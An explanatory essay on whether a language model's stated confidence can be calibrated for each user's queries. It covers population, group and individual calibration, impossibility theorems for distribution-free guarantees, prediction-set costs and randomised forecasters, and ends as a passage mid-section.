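# Individual calibration: can a model's confidence be calibrated for each user's queries?

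## What calibration promises, and to whom

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to events match how often those events occur. For example, a weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Forecasters have studied calibration for decades, and researchers now also measure it for large language models, where the event is that the model's answer is right.

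A model's confidence matters because the person reading an answer often cannot check it. Readers have reason to act on an answer given with 0.95 confidence, but to look elsewhere first if the confidence is 0.5. But calibration describes a large set of answers drawn from everyone who uses the model. One user contributes few of them, on few subjects, and often with one question leading to the next, so calibration across all users does not establish whether that user can rely on the model's confidence.

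### Calibration on average

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. It can come from the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), or from a prompt that asks the model to state a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these and badly calibrated by the other. Users of a chat assistant see only the text, so the figures for current models below all concern stated confidence.

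Write C for the confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model has population calibration if, for every confidence p that it gives,

E[Y | C = p] = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, pooled across all users, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are right.

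The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
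|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.045. The model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third, but these errors do not cancel because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap. Errors within a row do cancel, so if 250 of the answers at 0.9 concern cooking and are nearly all right, they offset 250 on contract law that are right far less often, and the table does not show the difference between the two topics.

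A low ECE is also easy to get. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A dummy estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00. This was slightly better than the 0.01 of an informed estimator, which gave each answer the question's actual chance of being answered correctly. The dummy lacks sharpness, the extent to which forecasts move away from the overall average towards 0 or 1. The informed estimator did better on the Brier score, the average of (C − Y)², with 0.17 against the dummy's 0.25 (lower is better).

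Evidence on the calibration of current models is thin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and found no calibration figure in any. Outside tests fill part of the gap. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 0.25 each time.

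That comparison needs care because the Brier score measures both calibration and sharpness, and the guesser is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model can have a middling score because it separates right from wrong answers poorly. But its expected score cannot exceed 0.25, whatever its accuracy, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score in the test at 0.367, is clearly miscalibrated.

Calibration is worse on very hard questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists each model's root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. The most accurate model is right 54.8% of the time and has an error of 39 percentage points. The lowest error on the list is 20 points. The organisers admitted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which lowers accuracy without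 necessarily lowering confidence. The figures therefore exaggerate how overconfident models are in ordinary use, but they are good evidence of how overconfident models are for users whose questions resemble the exam.

### One user inside the average

Suppose a developer fixed all this and shipped a model with perfect population calibration. What would a single user get?

We model each user as a probability distribution over questions. A night nurse's distribution, for example, puts a lot of weight on drug doses and little on tax law. Her query stream, the questions she asks the model over time, is drawn from that distribution. The population is a mixture of all users' distributions, each weighted by that user's share of all questions.

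Let a(u, p) be the accuracy of the answers that user u receives at confidence p, and let w(u, p) be the share of all answers at confidence p that go to user u. By the law of total probability,

E[Y | C = p] = Σ w(u, p) · a(u, p), summed over all users u.

So population accuracy at confidence p is a weighted average of the users' accuracies at confidence p. The weights depend on p because someone with hard questions may receive few of the answers at 0.9 and many of those at 0.5. Population calibration requires this average to equal p, which gives one equation for each level of confidence, with as many unknowns as there are users.

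Take p = 0.9 and a user who receives 1% of all answers at that level and finds half of them wrong. The population stays perfectly calibrated if everyone else has accuracy x, where

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × x = 0.9,

which gives x = 0.904. The others see 90.4% instead of 90%, and nobody among them would notice. If the unlucky user found *every* answer wrong, the others would need only 90.9%.

An audit is also unlikely to catch it. Suppose answers given at 0.9 confidence are correct exactly 90% of the time for the other users, so nothing offsets the unlucky user's lower accuracy. Population accuracy at 0.9 is then 89.6%. An evaluator would need about 22,500 independently graded answers at that confidence level for the gap of 0.4 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

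The same equation gives a lower bound on each user's accuracy. The other users' accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a user with weight w must have an accuracy of at least 1 − (1 − p)/w. At p = 0.9, this bound is above zero only if w is above 0.1. Population calibration therefore allows all of a user's answers at 0.9 to be wrong unless that user receives more than a tenth of all the answers given at that confidence. On a service with millions of users, nobody receives close to that share.

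The average does limit how many users can be badly off. Even if all the answers to other users were correct, at most a fifth of the answers given at 0.9 confidence could go to users for whom half are wrong (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9). That is still a large share, and the guarantee doesn't determine which users receive those answers.

This matters in practice because models err unevenly across subjects, so users who ask about different subjects can see different accuracy at the same confidence. In ConfidenceBench, whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration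 also differs widely between question sets. Its Brier score of 0.103 in ConfidenceBench means that its root-mean-square calibration error there is at most 32 points, since the square of that error cannot exceed the Brier score. On Humanity's Last Exam the error is 51 points, according to figures from Scale reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Models do lower their confidence on harder material. Scale, the company behind the exam's leaderboard, found that OpenAI's reasoning models have lower average confidence on the exam than on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the drop can be much too small, even after training that targets calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence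 below 0.5, and that wrong answers also clustered at high values. They then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalises the squared gap between confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but the model did not get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It had mostly moved its answers among a few favoured confidence values in a way that improved the average. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's success rate dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%. A student who works on the harder kind of problem therefore gets far fewer right answers than other users, with nearly the same stated confidence.

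### From everyone's questions to a single one

Such a student would want user calibration, which means that a share p of the answers one user receives at confidence p is expected to be right, or E[Y | C = p, user = u] = p. Comparing this property with guarantees that researchers have already ranked helps show how demanding it is.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) ranks four kinds of calibration by strength. The paper deals with forecasts of a quantity, such as a crime rate. Calibration there means that the true value falls below the forecaster's 30% mark 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The same ranking applies when the forecast is about whether an answer is right or wrong.

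The weakest form is population calibration, which Zhao and colleagues call average calibration. It holds for the mix of inputs on which it was measured and may fail on any other mix. Group calibration requires calibration within each of several groups of inputs named in advance, such as medical questions and legal questions. A much stronger form requires calibration within every subset that makes up at least some share δ of the inputs, whether or not it was named in advance. Zhao and colleagues call this adversarial group calibration because it must hold even if an adversary picks the worst such subset. The strongest form is individual calibration, where the confidence equals the true probability of being right for each single input. Impossibility theorems rule out guaranteeing individual calibration without further assumptions.

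User calibration, if it holds for every user, is stronger than population calibration and weaker than individual calibration. It implies population calibration because a weighted average of numbers that all equal p is p. Individual calibration implies user calibration because, if every question at confidence p has a true probability p of a right answer, then any selection of those questions, including one person's, is answered correctly with frequency p. This second step assumes that the input contains everything that affects whether the answer is right. Two drivers in different countries can type the same words about turning right at a red light and need different answers, so their country has to count as part of the question.

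The two middle guarantees offer a single user less than one might hope. A developer could in principle treat each user as a group, but the system would have to identify who is asking and have enough graded answers for that person. Zhao and colleagues note that group methods do not apply where the groups are unknown or hard to compute from the input, for example because privacy rules hide the relevant feature. The guarantee for every large subset does not require named groups, but it covers only subsets above a minimum size. With a million equally active users and δ = 0.01, that minimum is ten thousand times the size of one user's set of questions. Each user's questions lie inside many sets that large, but as with the 1% user, a set can be calibrated overall while one user's questions within it are not.

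User calibration is still an average over all of a user's questions. Suppose half of the answers a user gets at 0.8 confidence are about cooking, and 95% of those are right, while the other half are about tenancy law, and 65% are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the model is calibrated for this user at that confidence level. But a user who relies on the 0.8 will trust the tenancy law answers too much, and mistakes there are more serious.

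### What "the probability that this answer is right" can mean

Individual calibration refers to a true probability for a single input, but it is not obvious that one exists when a factual question and the model's answer are both fixed. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the answer is "Sydney", the answer is wrong every time the question is repeated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states formally that, once question and answer are both fixed, the confidence that minimises the Brier score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so any number in between has to be a frequency over something that varies.

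One candidate is the model's own output. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same question can produce "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next. Yang and colleagues define a model's expected accuracy on a question as the probability that a sampled answer is right. They call a match between confidence and that probability on each question "capability calibration", and contrast it with "response calibration", which compares confidence with the correctness of one particular answer.

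Yang and colleagues prove that the capability loss equals the expected response loss minus the variance of correctness on each question, averaged across questions. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its confidence is 0.7, its capability error is zero. Measured against single answers, the same confidence has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the variance of correctness on that question.

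An evaluator with an answer key can measure expected accuracy by sampling many answers and counting the correct ones. Yang and colleagues drew 100 per question. When the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, the questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1, so a single answer was a poor guide to what the model could do. They also asked models to state, from the question alone, how likely they were to get it right. The mean squared gap between Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and its expected accuracy was 0.05 on the school math problems of GSM8K and 0.47 on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, where random numbers between 0 and 1 would have had a gap of 0.31. So even when each question has a true probability that can be measured, a model's estimates can be close to it for one kind of user and worse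 than random for another.

But it is a probability about the model under particular sampling settings, and the user has only one answer. A model that writes "Sydney" on all hundred runs has an expected accuracy of 0, and one that always writes "Canberra" has 1. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong are common. For their training data, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the correctness of that answer. Of these targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, which happens only if all 50 answers were right or all 50 were wrong. On such questions, the expected accuracy from repeated sampling is the same 0 or 1 as the correctness of the single answer.

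The other reading lets the question vary. A confidence of 0.8 then means that 80% of answers to similar questions are right. This reading works for a fixed answer. Population calibration uses it, with "similar" meaning only that the answers received the same confidence. User calibration also depends on this reading, with the user's own questions as the comparison.

Treating confidence as a frequency among similar answers requires someone to choose which answers count as similar. An answer about the dose of a rare drug may belong both to the medical answers, 90% of which are right, and to the answers about rare drugs, 60% of which are right. Both figures can be correct. The narrower class looks more relevant to the person asking, but it contains fewer graded answers from which to estimate the frequency. If the class is so narrow that it contains only this answer, the frequency can only be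 0 or 1.

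## Why calibration for every single input cannot be guaranteed

A developer usually has to set the confidence for a question using evidence from other questions, because nobody has graded an answer to that question yet. Individual calibration requires this confidence to be correct for every question separately. Several theorems show that no number of graded answers can guarantee this without assumptions about how questions resemble each other or how often they recur.

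These guarantees are distribution-free, meaning they must hold whatever process generates the questions and correct answers. Most of the theorems also assume that no single input has positive probability, so a sample never contains the same input twice. The proofs depend on this.

### Two processes that produce the same data

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Two different processes could produce this result. In the chance process, the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, like the toss of a weighted coin. In the fixed process, it always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and the other 30% incorrectly, and nothing about a question reveals which group it belongs to.

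Under the chance process, the confidence of 0.7 is individually calibrated, but under the fixed process it is wrong for every question. It is too low by 0.3 on questions the model always gets right and too high by 0.7 on questions it always gets wrong. An evaluator who grades one answer to each of 10,000 different questions will find about 7,000 right answers under either process, so she could tell the two apart only by asking some of the questions again.

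Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for forecasts of a quantity, such as a crime rate. For each input x, their forecaster outputs a probability distribution, and the actual outcome falls at some percentile of it. If the forecast for x is correct, that percentile is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They measure the forecaster's error at x by the Wasserstein-1 distance between the percentile's actual distribution and this uniform one. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

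Proposition 1 in the paper concerns deterministic forecasters, which always give the same forecast for the same input (forecasters that randomise can avoid its conclusion). It applies to any test that takes such a forecaster and n examples with known outcomes, and returns yes or no on whether the forecaster is individually calibrated. Suppose no single input has positive probability, and the test returns yes with probability κ > 0 when the examples come from the true distribution F. Then there is another distribution F′, with the same mix of inputs, under which the test returns yes at least as often, although the forecaster's error is at least 1/4 at every input.

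The proof builds F′ from a fixed process:

1. For every input x, draw one outcome from the true distribution of outcomes at x and write it in a table. From now on, x always has that outcome.
2. Draw n inputs and read their outcomes from the table. Because no input repeats, each outcome is a fresh draw from the right distribution. Averaged over all the tables one might have written, the n examples therefore have exactly the same distribution as under F.
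3. The test sees only these examples and the forecaster, so its chance of answering yes, averaged over all tables, is κ. At least one table must reach the average or exceed it. That table defines F′.
4. Under F′ each input has a single possible outcome, which always falls at the same percentile of the forecast. A calibrated forecast would need that percentile to vary evenly between 0 and 1.

The constant 1/4 comes from the last step. Let u be the percentile at which the fixed outcome falls. All the probability sits at u, and calibration would need it spread evenly from 0 to 1. A share u of it has to move down, by u/2 on average, and a share 1 − u has to move up, by (1 − u)/2 on average. The error is therefore

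u²/2 + (1 − u)²/2.

This error is smallest at u = 1/2, where it equals 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. So even a forecaster whose median is exactly right for every input has an error of 1/4. For example, none of the outcomes fall below its 30% mark, though 30% of them should. At u = 0 or u = 1, the error is 1/2.

Unlike a crime statistic, a question of a given length can take only finitely many values, so some questions must have positive probability, and the proposition does not strictly apply. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite version of the argument that shows how little this changes. The argument replaces the true distribution with a very long list of points whose outcomes are already fixed, and draws the examples from that list. The examples look different from fresh ones only if the same entry is drawn twice. For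 n examples and a list of M entries, the chance of this is at most n²/M, so for 10,000 examples and a trillion entries it is at most 1 in 10,000. A test that certifies the forecaster under the true distribution will therefore certify it almost as often when every outcome comes from the list. For text, then, the argument depends on whether the graded sample contains repeated questions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm can guarantee an individually calibrated deterministic forecaster. Such a guarantee would serve as a test confirming that the forecaster is individually calibrated, and Proposition 1 rules out any such test.

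A test can still show that a forecaster is *not* individually calibrated. If only 60% of the answers a model gives with 0.9 confidence are right, the model fails population calibration and therefore individual calibration. But a forecaster that passes every such check may still give the wrong probability for every input.

Zhao and colleagues also show that nobody can certify calibration on every large subset of the inputs. Under a fixed process, one can sort the inputs by whether the outcome lies above or below the forecaster's median. One of the two groups contains at least half of all inputs, and its outcomes all fall on the same side of the median, so the error there is at least 1/8. Calibration therefore cannot be certified even if the guarantee covers only subsets that make up nearly half of the inputs. The groups in this proof are artificial because they depend on the forecaster's errors.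 But if a user happens to ask the questions that a model gets wrong, those questions form a small group of this kind.

### What the guarantee costs for prediction sets

A method that must provide a guarantee for every input has to give up precision, and this loss is easy to measure with prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of values that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, 1 − α. Barber and colleagues use the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. With α = 0.05, coverage on average means that such statements are true for 95% of patients. As with population calibration, they could still be false for every patient under 25. Conditional coverage, the counterpart of individual calibration, requires a 95% chance that the statement is true for each patient, given her age, history and symptoms.

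Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that prediction sets with distribution-free conditional coverage must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. No earlier patient matches a new patient exactly, so the data cannot rule out that people exactly like her react in a completely different way. A method that must be valid for every distribution has to allow for that possibility. A method can meet the requirement without using any data by outputting the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, but neither output gives the patient any information.

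Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to coverage of 1 − α on every subset of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the total. One way to meet it is to require a stricter overall coverage of 1 − αδ. Then even if all the misses fall within one subset of size δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α.

Take a service with a thousand equally active users, and suppose the developer does not know which questions belong to whom. To promise each of them 90% coverage, the developer sets α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, one user's share. The method then needs an overall coverage of

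1 − 0.1 × 0.001 = 99.99%.

Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better than this seemingly crude solution if it has to cover every subset of that size. Their lower bound allows only a small reduction in average set size, which a method can achieve by outputting somewhat wider sets most of the time and an empty set occasionally.

If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side, and a 99.99% interval extends 3.89. All thousand users therefore get intervals more than twice as wide, to protect any one of them who might otherwise get poor coverage. With a million users, the required coverage is 99.99999%, and the interval extends 5.33 standard deviations. It would be wider still if extreme errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

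The method also needs enough data to estimate such a rare event. Split conformal prediction, a standard way to get coverage on average without assumptions, sorts the errors on a held-out set and uses one of the largest as the half-width of every interval. For 99.99% coverage, it needs at least 9,999 held-out examples. With fewer, its intervals are infinite.

### From a range of values to the chance of being right

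An answer is either right or wrong, so the results about infinite ranges do not carry over directly. A prediction set for correctness can contain "right", "wrong" or both. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question. A method with 99.99% coverage could then leave out "wrong" for at most 0.1% of the answers. For the remaining 99.9%, the set would contain both values, so the reader would learn nothing about whether the answer is right.

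Even a method that knew the true probability was 90% could do no better at that level of coverage. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, therefore considers intervals for the probability itself. The task is to output an interval that contains π(x), the chance that the answer to question x is right, for at least a share 1 − α of new questions, under every possible distribution. This requirement is weaker than individual calibration, because the interval may miss for some questions and may be as wide as necessary.

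Barber proves that, if no question has positive probability, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. This is because π(x) equals the outcome under the fixed process, so an interval that contains π(x) also contains the outcome. The graded answers look the same under the chance process, so the method outputs the same intervals, and they contain the outcome just as often.

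An interval that has to reach 0 or 1 this often cannot be short. Suppose every question has the same chance p ≥ 0.5 of a right answer. Barber's lower bound on the average length is 1 − α/(2(1 − p)) if α is smaller than 1 − p, and (1 − p)/(2α) if α is between 1 − p and 0.5. For intervals with 90% coverage (α = 0.1), this gives:

| Chance of a right answer | Shortest possible average length |
|---|---|
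| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

The formula does not include the number of graded answers. Even with a billion graded answers, all consistent with an 80% chance on every question, an evaluator cannot output intervals with an average length below 0.75. The shortest valid procedure outputs the whole range from 0 to 1 for half of the questions and an interval from a random starting point up to 1 for the other half. Its intervals always contain 1 and contain 0 half of the time, so they contain the outcome with the required probability, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At p = 0.5, the bound is no lower than the average length from ignoring the data and outputting the whole range for 90% of questions and nothing for the rest.

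The bound shrinks towards zero as the true probabilities approach 0 or 1, and they are 0 or 1 once the question and answer are both fixed. But individual calibration then means knowing whether each answer is right, and if a developer could do that reliably, the user would not need a confidence score.

All this concerns the probability for a single question, whereas population calibration is easy to achieve. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, identify where between the two the guarantee fails. They first show that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when the inputs can be divided into cells so that its confidence for each input is the true accuracy in that input's cell. If all questions share one cell, the confidence is the model's overall accuracy, and if every question has its own cell, the model is individually calibrated. Calibrating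 a model therefore consists of choosing the cells and estimating the accuracy in each.

Estimation works without any assumption about the distribution if there are finitely many cells and the developer fixes them before looking at the graded answers. With B cells, N graded answers in a given cell and V the variance of correctness among them, the measured accuracy in every cell is within

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

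of the true one, with probability at least 1 − α. For ten cells, α = 0.1, and a cell in which 80% of 1,000 graded answers are right, the margin is 0.06. If the cell holds only 100 graded answers, the margin is 0.31.

The guarantee does not hold when the confidence can take any value in a continuous range. Each value may then occur only once in the data, so the argument about unrepeated questions applies to confidences too. Gupta and colleagues show that for at least one distribution, a distribution-free interval for the accuracy at a given score must have an average width of at least 0.5 − α, no matter how much data is available.

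This rules out distribution-free guarantees for some of the most common recalibration methods. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw scores by a number fitted to graded answers, so it gives different confidences to answers that had different scores. With α = 0.1, it cannot guarantee for every distribution that the error will be below 0.2 for 90% of answers. It may still work well on a given set of questions.

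A chat model that states its confidence in whole percentages uses at most 101 values, so a developer can recalibrate each value separately with a guarantee. But each value pools answers to all users' queries, so the guarantee covers only population calibration.

### Assumptions that escape the theorems

Repeated questions offer the most direct way around this limit. If a thousand users ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, an evaluator can grade the answers and estimate the model's accuracy on that question with a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. A developer can also create repeats by sampling, as Yang and colleagues did, to distinguish a chance process from a fixed one. However, grading the samples requires an answer key, and a developer who has the key can give the user the correct answer instead.

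Smoothness is the assumption that the chance of a right answer changes only gradually from one question to similar ones. If this holds, similar questions can stand in for repeats of the same question, and the estimated probability converges to the true one as data accumulate, though more slowly when the inputs have more dimensions. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify. The two processes above show why. Without repeats, they produce the same data, even though the chance process, with its constant 70%, is perfectly smooth and the fixed process is not smooth at all.

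A developer can also name groups in advance and require coverage only within them. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction for this purpose. For a new input, their method finds every sufficiently large group that contains it, computes an interval width from each group's errors, and uses the widest. The intervals have the required coverage in every named group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, whatever the distribution of the data.

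The groups may overlap and there may be infinitely many, but the collection must not be too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. The intervals come close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)². If the collection can separate almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, restricting coverage to these groups gains nothing over the strict overall coverage described above. The proof of this requires coverage for any data whose order carries no information, a slightly stronger requirement than coverage for independent data. For example, suppose a developer represents each question as a point in 1,000 dimensions and wants coverage in every ball. Balls in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,001, so with fewer than 500 examples, restricting the groups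 to balls gains nothing.

A guarantee for a named group helps a user only to the extent that her questions resemble the rest of the group. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, describe group coverage and most other relaxed targets as assigning weights to the inputs and requiring the weighted miss rate to stay below α. Full conditional coverage requires this for every weighting, and group coverage only for weightings that pick out a named group. A user can also be represented by a weighting, one that favours the questions she asks more often than other people do. Lee and Ren's method exactly controls an average of the miss rates across a chosen collection of weightings, for any distribution and any sample size. If the collection consisted of users, the miss rate would be low for most of them, but the method would not guarantee a low miss rate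 for any particular user.

Gupta and colleagues cover a case that comes even closer to user calibration. Suppose the model's chance of answering a given question correctly does not depend on who asks it, and the developer knows how much more or less often a particular user asks each question than the population does. The developer can then weight graded answers to everyone's questions by that ratio. With enough data, the weighted accuracy in each cell approaches the model's accuracy on that user's questions in the cell, so the developer can calibrate the model's confidence for the user without any graded answers to her questions.

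Gupta and colleagues require the ratio to stay between two positive limits, but a user who never asks about tax law has a ratio of zero on tax questions. The size of the upper limit relative to the lower one also matters, because the error bound grows with the square of that quotient. If the quotient becomes ten times larger, the developer needs ten thousand times as many graded answers for the same bound. In practice the developer also has to estimate the ratio, and Gupta and colleagues point out that this always requires some assumption about the distribution.

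### Whether the worst cases matter

The fixed process in these proofs looks contrived because it assigns right and wrong answers to questions without any pattern. By contrast, a real model that correctly names the capital of Australia for one wording of the question will nearly always do so for other wordings. A developer might reasonably ask why these theorems should matter for a real product.

This objection has some force against Proposition 1, which shows that a bad distribution exists for each test but not that it resembles anything people ask. Barber's lower bound is harder to dismiss because it applies to *every* distribution without repeated inputs, however orderly. Even if each question had an 80% chance of a right answer, the intervals would have an average length of at least 0.75, because the method has to be valid for all distributions. Users with ordinary questions therefore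 get wide intervals too.

The developer can drop that requirement and assume that patternless processes do not occur. This is sensible, and most practical methods make some version of this assumption. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption, which the developer cannot confirm from graded answers to unrepeated questions.

A model's accuracy can also change more sharply between similar questions than the Australian example suggests. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" has almost the same wording as the question about a toddler, but a model can easily be right about the adult and wrong about the toddler. If its confidence is based on an average over similar questions, a parent asking about a toddler would get a number that mostly reflects the model's accuracy on adult doses.

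Knowing that the true probabilities have *some* minimum degree of smoothness does not solve this either. Barber recounts older results about estimating a curve from noisy data. When only the minimum smoothness is known, an interval for the curve at one given point cannot take advantage of any extra smoothness. An interval that is allowed to miss the curve at a small share of points can do so, but only up to about twice the assumed smoothness. A parent's question about one dose corresponds to the single given point.

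A forecaster can still be individually calibrated despite these impossibility results. Zhao and colleagues note that their own training method is compatible with the results because it does not always succeed. Its success depends on the data and on the assumptions built into the model. Similarly, a language model's confidence might be accurate for every question a night nurse asks, but its developer could not prove this from graded answers to other questions. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a single method could guarantee coverage on small subsets when the distribution is well behaved, and only on average when it is not.

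## Randomised confidence as a way round the impossibility

The proof that nobody can certify individual calibration applies only to deterministic forecasters. Zhao and colleagues get round it with a forecaster that uses a random number to shift its forecast up or down, so a fixed outcome lands at a different percentile each time. This works for forecasts of a quantity, but not for the probability that an answer is right.

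### A forecast that varies around a fixed outcome

Suppose a neighbourhood has exactly 40 burglaries every year, and a forecaster outputs normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10. If the forecaster always centres the distribution on 40, the outcome always falls at the median, so the forecaster is not individually calibrated.

A randomised forecaster first draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It then centres its forecast at 40 − 10·z(r), where z(r) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability r.

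| r | Centre of the forecast | 90% interval | Percentile of the outcome, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 61 | 44 to 77 | 2nd |
| 0.10 | 53 | 36 to 69 | 10th |
| 0.30 | 45 | 29 to 62 | 30th |
| 0.50 | 40 | 24 to 56 | 50th |
| 0.90 | 27 | 11 to 44 | 90th |

The percentile of the outcome always equals r, and r is uniform, so the percentile is too. The outcome falls below the 30% mark in 30% of forecasts, and the 90% interval contains it in 90% of them. The forecaster is individually calibrated for this neighbourhood even though the outcome never changes.

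This example assumes that the forecaster has the right centre. Suppose its best guess is 35 instead, so that the forecasts vary around 35. If d is the error of the guess, s the standard deviation of each forecast and Φ the standard normal distribution function, the calibration error (again the Wasserstein-1 distance from uniform) is

Φ(d/(s√2)) − 1/2.

With d = 5 and s = 10 this is 0.14, below the 0.25 that any deterministic forecaster must have when the outcome is fixed. With s = 50 it is 0.03. A forecaster can therefore approach individual calibration just by making its forecasts vaguer and shifting them further, without better information about the neighbourhood. But at s = 50, one forecast in ten has its centre above 99.

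### The condition, and how to train for it

Let h[x, r](y) be the percentile at which the outcome y falls in the forecast for input x after the draw r. Individual calibration requires this percentile to be uniform at every x. Zhao and colleagues train the percentile to be close to r itself, which is a sufficient but not necessary condition. The calibration error at x is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution of the percentiles and the uniform distribution, which is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other. Moving each percentile to its own r is one way to do this, so the error is at most the average of |h[x, r](y) − r|.

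An evaluator can estimate the average gap across all inputs without seeing any input twice, because each example gives one value of the gap. Suppose the average is 0.05 on 10,000 fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is below 0.063 with 95% confidence, so at most about a quarter of inputs can have a calibration error above 0.25, though the evaluator does not learn which ones. A deterministic forecaster cannot achieve a small average gap, because its percentiles do not depend on r.

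In Zhao and colleagues' implementation, a neural network receives x and r and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Training draws a new r for each example at every step and minimises

L_cal = (1/n) Σ |h[xᵢ, rᵢ](yᵢ) − rᵢ|.

This loss alone would be useless, because a trivial forecaster can bring it to zero. The forecaster ignores x and puts probability r on a value below every possible outcome and the rest on a value above every possible outcome. Any outcome then falls at percentile r, so the forecaster is individually calibrated for every input, but its forecasts are uninformative.

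Zhao and colleagues therefore add a term for sharpness, the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast gives more density to the actual outcome:

L = (1 − α) · L_cal + α · L_NLL.

Setting α to 1 gives standard training, and values near 0 train almost entirely for calibration. The second term also matters because L_cal can penalise a perfect forecast. Suppose outcomes at x vary and a deterministic forecaster outputs their exact distribution. Its percentiles are uniform but independent of r, and the average gap between two independent uniform numbers is 1/3, so this forecast scores far worse on L_cal than the trivial one.

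The perfect forecast is also a counterexample to the conference abstract's claim that individual calibration is possible "if and only if" predictions are randomised. Another version of the abstract omits "and only if".

Low loss in training does not guarantee low error on new inputs. In *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, Liu, Cai and Li (2023) describe existing methods for individual calibration as largely heuristic and lacking statistical guarantees. They propose nonparametric methods, prove matching upper and lower bounds on the calibration error, and use these bounds to analyse how the number of input dimensions limits how low the error can be.

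### Unknown groups and exploitative customers

Zhao and colleagues' first experiment tests whether the method improves calibration for groups not specified during training. They predicted the crime rates of communities from features such as racial composition, using forecasters trained with different values of α. They measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated group containing 20% of the test data. Because such a group may have no meaningful description, they also split the data at the median of each feature and looked for the worst-calibrated group among these halves and their pairwise intersections.

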